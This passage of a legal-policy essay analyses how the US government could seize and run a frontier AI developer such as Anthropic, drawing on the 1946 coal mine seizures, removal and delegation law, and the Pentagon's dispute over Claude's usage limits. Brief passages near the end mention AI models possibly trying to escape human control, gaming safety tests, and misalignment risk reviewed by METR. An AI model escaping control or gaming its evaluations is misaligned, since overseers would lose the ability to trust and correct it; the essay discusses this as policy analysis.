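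In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld President Trump's dismissal of Federal Trade Commission member Rebecca Slaughter, although he had not given the kind of reason the statute required. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the President, so those who exercise it for him must be removable at will. He considered the commission's work executive because it issued binding rules, judged cases and sued companies. By six votes to three, the Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had protected the commission's members from removal without such a reason.

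If Congress created a board with fixed terms to run seized companies independently of the White House, its members would almost certainly lose their job protection under this ruling, because they would be giving orders to private companies under an act of Congress. On the same day, the Court upheld job protection for the Federal Reserve's governors, but it relied on the central bank's distinctive history, which a new seizure agency could not claim.

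Congress has a better chance of protecting an Administrator below the Secretary from removal. The Court did not expressly decide in *Slaughter* whether Congress may protect inferior officers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). In *United States v. Perkins* (1886), a case about a naval cadet engineer, the Court had held that Congress may limit the removal of inferior officers appointed by a department head. After *Slaughter*, District Judge Michael Nachmanoff ruled that *Perkins* was still good law and that Congress could protect Comans from removal, according to Baker and colleagues.

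The government argues that *Perkins* covers only inferior officers with limited duties and no policymaking or administrative authority. If the Supreme Court agrees, Congress could not protect a Coal Mines Administrator from removal, because his whole job was administration. Such protection could also weaken the argument that he was an inferior officer. A drafter would be unwise to make a seizure law depend on his independence.

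Procedural rules are safer because, as the Congressional Research Service notes, the Supreme Court has never questioned general rules on how agencies must carry out their work. Congress could require the Senate to confirm the Administrator, or require a board to have a quorum or a supermajority to act. During a seizure, though, a missing board member could hold up an urgent safety order.

Congress should also decide at the start when the power will end. In a concurring opinion in Slaughter's case, Justice Gorsuch doubted that Congress would have given independent agencies so much power if it had known that Presidents would control them. Taking power back is hard because a President can veto a bill that would do so. The expiry clause in the War Labor Disputes Act ended the last coal seizure without requiring Truman's agreement or a new vote.

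### Federal power in private hands

If an operating manager is not an officer, he is a private person helping to carry out a federal program. The main limit on such arrangements is the private nondelegation doctrine, which restricts Congress from handing its power to private parties. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* traces the doctrine to *Carter v. Carter Coal Company* (1936), which involved the company whose mines Truman seized twice in 1946. In that case, the Supreme Court struck down a provision of a 1935 law that let most of the coal producers in a region, by agreement with their miners, set wages that bound the others.

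Congress replaced the law, and in 1940 the Court upheld the new version in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins*. The Court held that coal producers could help a federal agency set minimum prices because they "function subordinately" to the agency, which made the final decision. That agency's work later passed to the Bituminous Coal Division, which supplied most of Ickes's first staff for the seized mines.

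The Supreme Court took a similar approach in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, decided the same day in 2025 as Braidwood's case. The Federal Communications Commission makes telecommunications carriers pay into a fund that subsidizes service, and it appointed a private nonprofit company to run the fund day to day. Each quarter the company sends the commission projections of the fund's expenses, which the commission must approve before using them to set the charge. The Court upheld the arrangement by six votes to three. According to SCOTUSblog, it found that the commission had kept all the decision-making authority and took only non-binding advice from the company.

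An operating manager has an even better defense for most of his work. When Garland decided where to dig, he was using Pewee's rights over its own mine and making no rules for other companies. The doctrine would matter more if the government let a manager make decisions that bind outsiders, such as which rival companies could buy scarce coal. An official would then have to approve those decisions.

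Approval would have to be more than a formality, although the Court has not said how much review is enough. The fund's administrator submits specific figures for the commission to approve four times a year, but a mine manager makes dozens of decisions a day and reports few of them. If an agency never objected, a court might find that the manager had been making federal policy himself.

The manager's own interests could also be a problem. The Congressional Research Service's *Privatization and the Constitution* describes cases on whether giving power to partly private bodies violates the right to due process. A competitor could fairly object to orders from a manager who owned 30 percent of a rival.

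### Naval officers in civilian jobs

Krug relied on naval officers, and a modern Secretary might want to do the same. A law that bars military officers from many civil offices dates to 1870, according to Defense One (2018). But in 1946 that ban appears to have applied only to the Army. A separate provision for the Navy covered diplomatic and consular posts, so Moreell probably broke no statutory ban when he took charge of the coal program while on active duty.

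By the late 1960s, Congress had extended the ban on officers accepting civil office to the Regular Navy, which the U.S. Code then listed by name. Under the older text, which the Justice Department quoted, an officer who accepted a civil office lost his military appointment. Congress softened the law in 1983 and provided, in a passage reprinted in the U.S. Code (2022), that the earlier ban did not invalidate anything officers had done as part of their assigned duties.

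Under the current rule, section 973 of Title 10, an active-duty officer needs authorization by law to hold an elected office, one that requires Senate confirmation, or one on the government's senior executive pay scale. He can hold other federal civil offices if his superiors assign or detail him to them, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §973*.

If Congress required Senate confirmation for the Administrator, an active-duty officer like Moreell would have to retire before serving, unless Congress also authorized active-duty officers to hold the position. If Congress instead let the Secretary appoint the Administrator to a lower-paid post, section 973 would allow an active-duty officer to serve by ordinary assignment.

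Section 973 does not replace the Appointments Clause, though. In *Weiss v. United States* (1994), a Marine argued that the judge at his court-martial needed a second appointment beyond a military commission. The Supreme Court disagreed because the President and Senate had already made the judge an officer, Congress had not required anything more, and military justice was a normal part of an officer's work.

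Moreell's experience in construction and oil made him a sensible choice, but running a coal company is not part of a naval officer's duties. To be safe, Congress should give the Secretary the power to appoint military officers to the civil post, and the Secretary should formally appoint any officer who fills it.

### Three ways to fill the manager's post

Congress could have the Secretary appoint the incumbent manager as an officer of the United States. The manager could then make decisions in the government's name without waiting for an order from Washington, and it would be clear who was responsible for a bad one.

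Garland's financial interests are the strongest objection. Federal criminal law generally bars officers from taking part in government decisions that affect their own finances, unless they receive a waiver. Almost everything Garland decided at Pewee affected his shares and the money the company owed him. A waiver would leave him using public power over his own investment, while an order to sell his interests would give him a good reason to decline the job. The head of a frontier AI developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models, could face the same choice with a much larger stake. An appointee would also have to actually accept the job. A President could hardly make someone an officer by waiting ten days for him to object, as Ickes did with the coal companies.

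The coal program kept each mine's existing manager as a private agent and put federal officers above him. This arrangement needs the fewest appointments and is consistent with the private delegation cases, provided that the officers keep the decisions that bind other people. It is probably the easiest version to defend in court.

The arrangement can be lawful and still fail, because courts mainly ask whether an officer could overrule the manager. Krug could have overruled the manager at Centralia at any time. Congress could reduce the risk of failure by requiring an officer's written approval for certain decisions and funding enough staff to examine them. But the manager would still control most of what those staff learned about the company, and each required approval would slow him down.

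Replacing the incumbent manager solves the problem of divided loyalty. The new manager could be an officer with no shares in the company, and the Secretary could give him as much authority as the job required. Willcox and Landis preferred this for the top post.

The difficulty is finding someone who can do the work. Even Ralph Fox's small mine went from a profit to a loss within weeks of his removal. A new chief executive would also depend on the old one's subordinates, who might resent him or leave. If they stayed, they would know the business much better than he did, and he could end up signing decisions they had already made.

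## Dividing authority inside a seized AI developer

As of early December 2026, the United States had not seized a frontier AI developer. In November, *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro, 2026) discussed a seizure as a hypothetical that might be unlikely to happen soon. But federal officials had already punished Anthropic over the limits it placed on its Claude models, and a court had accepted that the company's influence over those models could threaten national security.

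### What officials have claimed and done

Anthropic's contracts prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance. The Pentagon wanted the company to relax those terms, and the company refused. On February 27 and March 3, 2026, President Trump and Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. They ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defense contractors from doing any business with it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

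Hegseth relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California held that the designation under one was unconstitutional retaliation. On September 25, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under the other, 2–1.

Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), noted that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an operation abroad. Katsas concluded that the Pentagon had reasonably feared Anthropic might change Claude's design to block work the Pentagon considered authorized (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label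 Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

Anthropic argued that the law covered only people with bad intentions, such as hostile foreign governments. Katsas answered that the risk depended on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had aimed the law at deliberate subversion by deception. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a technology trade association's critique, supports Henderson's view. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse thought the court probably would.

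The ruling complicates any plan to seize a developer and keep its managers. If Anthropic's influence over Claude is a security risk while the company is private, it would remain one after a seizure, because the same people would still have that influence as operating managers. The risk would be smaller in one respect, because the government could give them orders and dismiss them, which it cannot do with a supplier's staff. Katsas decided only that the Pentagon's fear was reasonable, so his opinion is not evidence that Anthropic's staff would secretly disobey an order.

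After an early ruling in the dispute that April, acting Attorney General Todd Blanche made a broader claim about the military's use of AI models. He wrote that "operational control" belonged to the President and the Department of War, "not a tech company", the news site MeriTalk reported. He did not claim a power to run the company that makes the models.

In June, Trump said the government might take equity stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Under one proposal, OpenAI would donate shares to a public wealth fund. Such a small stake would give the public part of the profits but would not let officials choose the managers.

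Some writers want the government to go much further. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold. Three days later, in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) stressed that he wanted to expropriate the companies and had never meant to rescue them. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes both government control and ownership, and notes that earlier information technologies prompted similar demands.

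Porcaro writes that a government holding most of the votes could hire and fire directors and executives, but it might also keep running the business more or less as before. He does not say who would replace the executives. A full seizure would probably need a new statute.

### How a developer differs from a coal mine

The government and the coal operators disagreed about wages, but both wanted the mines to produce the same coal. Officials might likewise seize an AI developer just to keep its models running, for example if it ran out of money while hospitals and government agencies depended on them. The existing managers would be the obvious people to do that.

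Porcaro instead imagines a company that is close to building an especially dangerous technology, or one that has produced a bioweapon in its laboratory. Officials would then want the company to stop something its managers had chosen to do or failed to prevent.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic falls somewhere in between. The Pentagon's push to use Claude more resembles a demand for output, but it wanted Claude for work that Anthropic had deliberately ruled out. Ickes never had to order a coal company to produce something its president thought wrong to make.

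Officials would also have far fewer sites to supervise, since Trump named only three AI companies and Krug held thousands of coal mines. The government could put a whole team inside each company, which it could not have done at every mine. Six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, already work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

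The government could easily do without any single mine, and in April 1947 Krug closed hundreds at once. Officials who mismanaged an AI developer could harm all of its models. Many customers could switch to a rival, as the Pentagon evidently thought it could when it excluded Claude. But a rival's engineers would not know how the seized company had built its systems, whereas an experienced mining official could have given useful advice at almost any mine.

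An AI developer is also harder to inspect than a mine. Admiral Boone could check a complaint about a mine by going underground. When the D.C. Circuit heard Anthropic's case, Judge Neomi Rao called the company's model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

METR's review of an Anthropic risk report suggests how much an outsider can establish. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing unintended aims was low, but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They worked only from the company's internal version of the report.

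METR had much deeper access for a later study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Possession would solve that problem, because the government would hold the company's records. But METR also found that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain about it. At a seized AI developer, officials might therefore be ready to act without knowing whether there was a hazard, whereas at Centralia inspectors had identified the hazard and officials failed to act.

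Some mistakes at an AI developer would also be permanent. A coal company could often make up lost production later, but it could not undo an explosion. An AI model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are stored in files. A developer can switch off a model running on its own computers, but it cannot get the weights back once other people have copied them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately.

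The government could make irreversible mistakes of its own. Its orders could drive away the people who understood a training run, and they might never return. Halting the run would be easier to reverse, because the government would lose mostly time and money if it later changed its mind.

### Who would make each decision

If a seized AI developer were run like the coal mines, federal officials could decide almost anything, but the retained manager would make most decisions until an official intervened. The table applies this arrangement to a developer. Its last two columns are inferences from the coal record, not anyone's published plan.

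| Decision | Who would decide under the coal pattern | If the aim is to keep services running | If the aim is to change or stop the company's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily research | The manager | Works well | Works only if officials can see what the company is doing |
| Large training runs | The manager; an official might review the cost | Works for routine updates | An officer should approve each run first |
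| Model release | The manager | Works for models already in use | An officer should approve each release first |
| Custody of model weights | The manager, who would list them as property | Risky | An officer should control copying |
| Safety testing | Company staff, with outside inspectors reporting problems | Works if testing was sound before | Testers should report directly to an officer |
| Customer contracts | The manager | Works well | Depends on whether the contracts caused the seizure |
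| Pay | Federal officials | Works if the money is enough | Works if the money is enough |
| Staff departures | Each employee | Officials can only persuade | Officials can only persuade |

Daily research resembles the choice of where to dig, which officials left to Pewee's president, Frank Garland. Researchers run many small experiments, and the work would stop if an official had to approve each one. But leaving the digging to Garland meant that nobody checked it. A similar lack of attention would be more dangerous at a developer whose models do some of the research. Claude leads 26 percent of Anthropic's AI development tasks, according to a critic's list discussed in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). An official who wanted to end a line of research would have to check what both the staff and the models were working on.

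A large training run is more like the unusual payments that some coal companies had to clear with the Administrator. The same critic's list put Anthropic's computing deals at $500 billion. But the coal rule protected only a company's working capital, so a federal accountant applying it could approve a training run without learning anything about the resulting model.

If officials feared the model, they would need to approve a large training run before it started and agree on points at which they could stop it. They would also need their own definition of "large", since a manager could divide one run into several smaller ones. But managers might not want to do this, because they might already agree with the government about some limits. According to *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety.

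Coal companies chose their own buyers, and a developer's manager would similarly choose when to release a model. This would work if officials only wanted to preserve public access to existing models. But an officer should have to approve the release of a new model in writing, especially if the company plans to publish the weights, and silence should count as refusal. Ickes, by contrast, treated a company president's silence as consent to become operating manager.

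The power to block a release is already a political issue. Anthropic drafted a federal bill that later leaked. Nathan Calvin, the critic whose list Mowshowitz discusses, thought the bill would set an enormously high bar for the executive branch to stop a company from developing or deploying a model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that the company could have handled the matter better. A seizure law would have to specify whether such rules still applied to a company under government control.

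The coal rules are least useful for custody of the model weights. The property lists that operating managers sent to Washington were good enough for locomotives and timber, which nobody could duplicate. A list of weights would show where the official copies were, but not whether someone had made another copy before the seizure.

Officials would have to secure the model weights first, whatever the purpose of the seizure. Moving them to a government site would create one more copy to guard, and the company's engineers would still need access to run the models for customers. It would probably be safer to leave the weights in place and require both a federal officer and a company employee to approve any transfer. Ending possession would also be harder than it was with the coal mines, because the owner of an AI model would have trouble proving that officials had not kept a copy.

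If a seized AI developer were run like the coal mines, the people who found problems in safety testing would not be the ones who could order repairs, as happened at Centralia. Anthropic's current arrangement already has some of the same weaknesses. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. But METR's team, despite its access, cannot order the company to fix anything, and Anthropic can require it to redact certain sensitive findings.

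Anthropic also says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. An incumbent manager would usually own some, so he should not decide whether a model has passed its safety tests. The testers should report to an officer who can halt the work the same day. That officer would still have no equivalent of the mine safety code, which told inspectors how to control coal dust. Cotra writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. It is also hard to tell whether a model that does well on existing tests has merely learned to game them.

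The coal pattern would suit a government that wanted continuity in customer contracts. The manager would honor existing contracts and find new customers, as operating managers did at the mines. He would also keep the company's established policies, including any ban on using its models for surveillance, until an official told him otherwise.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows why that instruction might achieve little by itself. An officer could easily strike the ban from a contract, but Anthropic also trains some of its principles into Claude. To remove those, the government would need the company's researchers to retrain the model, so a decision about a customer would also involve the company's research.

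Federal officials took control of pay at the coal mines, and they would probably need to do so at a developer. A researcher whose pay depended on the company's share price might lose a great deal when the government took over. Krug got the miners back to work by offering terms that the operators had refused, and a modern Secretary could offer researchers large payments to stay. The Secretary would also have to decide which researchers to pay, and would probably need the existing managers' advice.

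He could not stop people from leaving, just as Krug could not make miners work. Miners near Centralia had few other jobs that paid as well, but an AI researcher can often go to a rival company, and Porcaro warns that engineers might flee. The miners had preferred working for the government to working for the operators on the old terms, but AI researchers might prefer to work for the company. Employees of Anthropic's competitors OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit.

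### A release halted on Monday

Suppose the government has seized Anthropic under a law modeled on the coal Regulations and kept its chief executive as operating manager. The company plans to publish a new model's weights on Thursday. On Monday a federal official sees a worrying test result and orders a halt. The chief executive replies that the board must consent.

His argument would be weak under the Regulations. A manager had to obey the Administrator's orders, and the consent procedure covered only actions the company's rules did not let him take alone. A chief executive can usually postpone a release without asking anyone. But if the board had voted for the Thursday date, he could argue that only the board could change it.

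The official might then follow the old procedure by mistake and wait for the Administrator, who would have no deadline, to rule on the board's refusal. A coal mine could carry on as before during the wait. But Anthropic could publish the weights on Thursday, before the Administrator ruled, so a board that could delay an order for four days could in effect veto it.

Two precedents from coal support a faster response. Regional managers could give urgent instructions without asking Washington first, and in the Jones & Laughlin case Judge Clark held that while the government had the mines, the decision to recognize a union was the government's. By the same reasoning, the official could halt the release without the board. Under a new law, such an order should take effect at once and stay in force while the board objects. The company could still claim compensation for its losses, and fear of a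 very large claim might make the official hesitate.

Who sat on the board would depend on what the government had seized. Porcaro describes Anthropic's unusual structure. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a Class T share that lets it appoint most of the directors, and a company owned by the founders holds a Class F share with 50.1 percent of the voting power. Neither share carries a claim to profits, but together they control the company.

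If officials took possession of Anthropic's offices, computers and weights, as Ickes did with the mines, the Trust and the founders would keep their shares. They could still choose directors during the seizure, and the chief executive would have to ask their board for permission to obey the government. Congress could avoid this by suspending the board's power over releases, weights and training runs while leaving its other powers in place.

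The government could instead seize the Class T and Class F shares and appoint its own directors. Porcaro thinks this might cost far less than the $1.4 trillion valuation at which Anthropic hoped to go public, although courts might be skeptical of the novel method. The chief executive could then no longer use the board as an excuse. This would go well beyond the coal arrangement, in which the companies' shareholders kept their shares and their directors. At OpenAI, the government would have to deal with a nonprofit that owns 26 percent of the stock but can appoint the whole board.

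The Trust might also agree with the official. Anthropic warned investors that the Trust might act against other shareholders' financial interests, and as a public benefit corporation the company may put its stated purpose ahead of profit. Directors chosen on that basis could well support a halt for safety reasons. They might also resist an order to release a version of Claude without its limits on surveillance. A law that let officials issue any order without the board's consent would remove this check on bad orders. Congress could reduce that danger by letting officials halt a release on their own authority but requiring more steps before they could force one.

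Even a valid order would stop the release only if the engineers obeyed it. The official would need his own technical staff in the building who could block the transfer of the weights. Without them, the engineers could still publish the model the day after he dismissed the chief executive. The Coal Mines Administration's slow removal of Ralph Fox did little harm because his mine kept producing coal in the meantime.

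### Keeping or replacing the managers

An AI developer's incumbent managers know which results to trust, which systems are fragile and which colleagues to ask. Frances Perkins's remark that the Bureau of Mines did not know how to run a coal mine would apply even more to government officials at an AI developer. Fox's mine lost money under naval officers even though they were only trying to dig the same coal.

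Keeping the managers might also keep the staff, since employees who would not work for a federal appointee might stay for someone they already trusted. Every researcher who left could take knowledge to a company that the government did not control. The managers might also share the government's aim. If the company had already slowed its training and let in outside evaluators, officials might improve safety more by cooperating with the managers than by replacing them.

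Incumbent managers could also protect the public from the officials. If the government seized a developer to use its models for domestic surveillance, a manager who refused would at least force it to act openly. A hand-picked replacement might comply without outsiders knowing.

The case for replacing managers depends partly on why the government seized the company. The Presidents protected managers at the coal companies, which had not disobeyed anyone, but usually did not protect managers at companies that had defied the War Labor Board. If officials seized an AI developer because of its managers' decisions, wartime practice would favor replacing those managers.

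The incumbents would also control most of what the government knew. Garland told Washington about his miners' hours because he wanted an exception, but nobody there seems to have learned about the weak pillars in his mine. A chief executive who believed a model was safe could sincerely describe an ambiguous test as reassuring, and an official might have no way to check. An executive who owned shares could also lose a fortune by recommending a halt.

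Replacing leaders would be more practical in AI than it was in coal because there are few AI companies. The Administrator could never have found hundreds of mine managers at once, but a government that prepared in advance might recruit one or two capable leadership teams. Those teams would still depend on the people below them. The D.C. Circuit's reasoning faces the same problem, since the people best able to alter a model are its researchers and engineers. Replacing only the chief executive would leave most of the risk that worried the Pentagon.

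If the government seized an AI developer to keep its services running, it should probably keep the managers and have a federal officer guard the weights. If it seized the developer because of the company's own conduct, it should probably keep most of the researchers but put outsiders in charge of releases, large training runs, safety testing and the weights. The chief executive could keep running the rest of the business if he accepted those limits. If he did not, the government would lose less by removing him, because it would already control the most dangerous decisions.

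Either plan would require the government to choose its people before the seizure, because an employee of an AI developer could copy a model's weights on the first day. Ickes did not create the Coal Mines Administration until almost two months after he took the mines.
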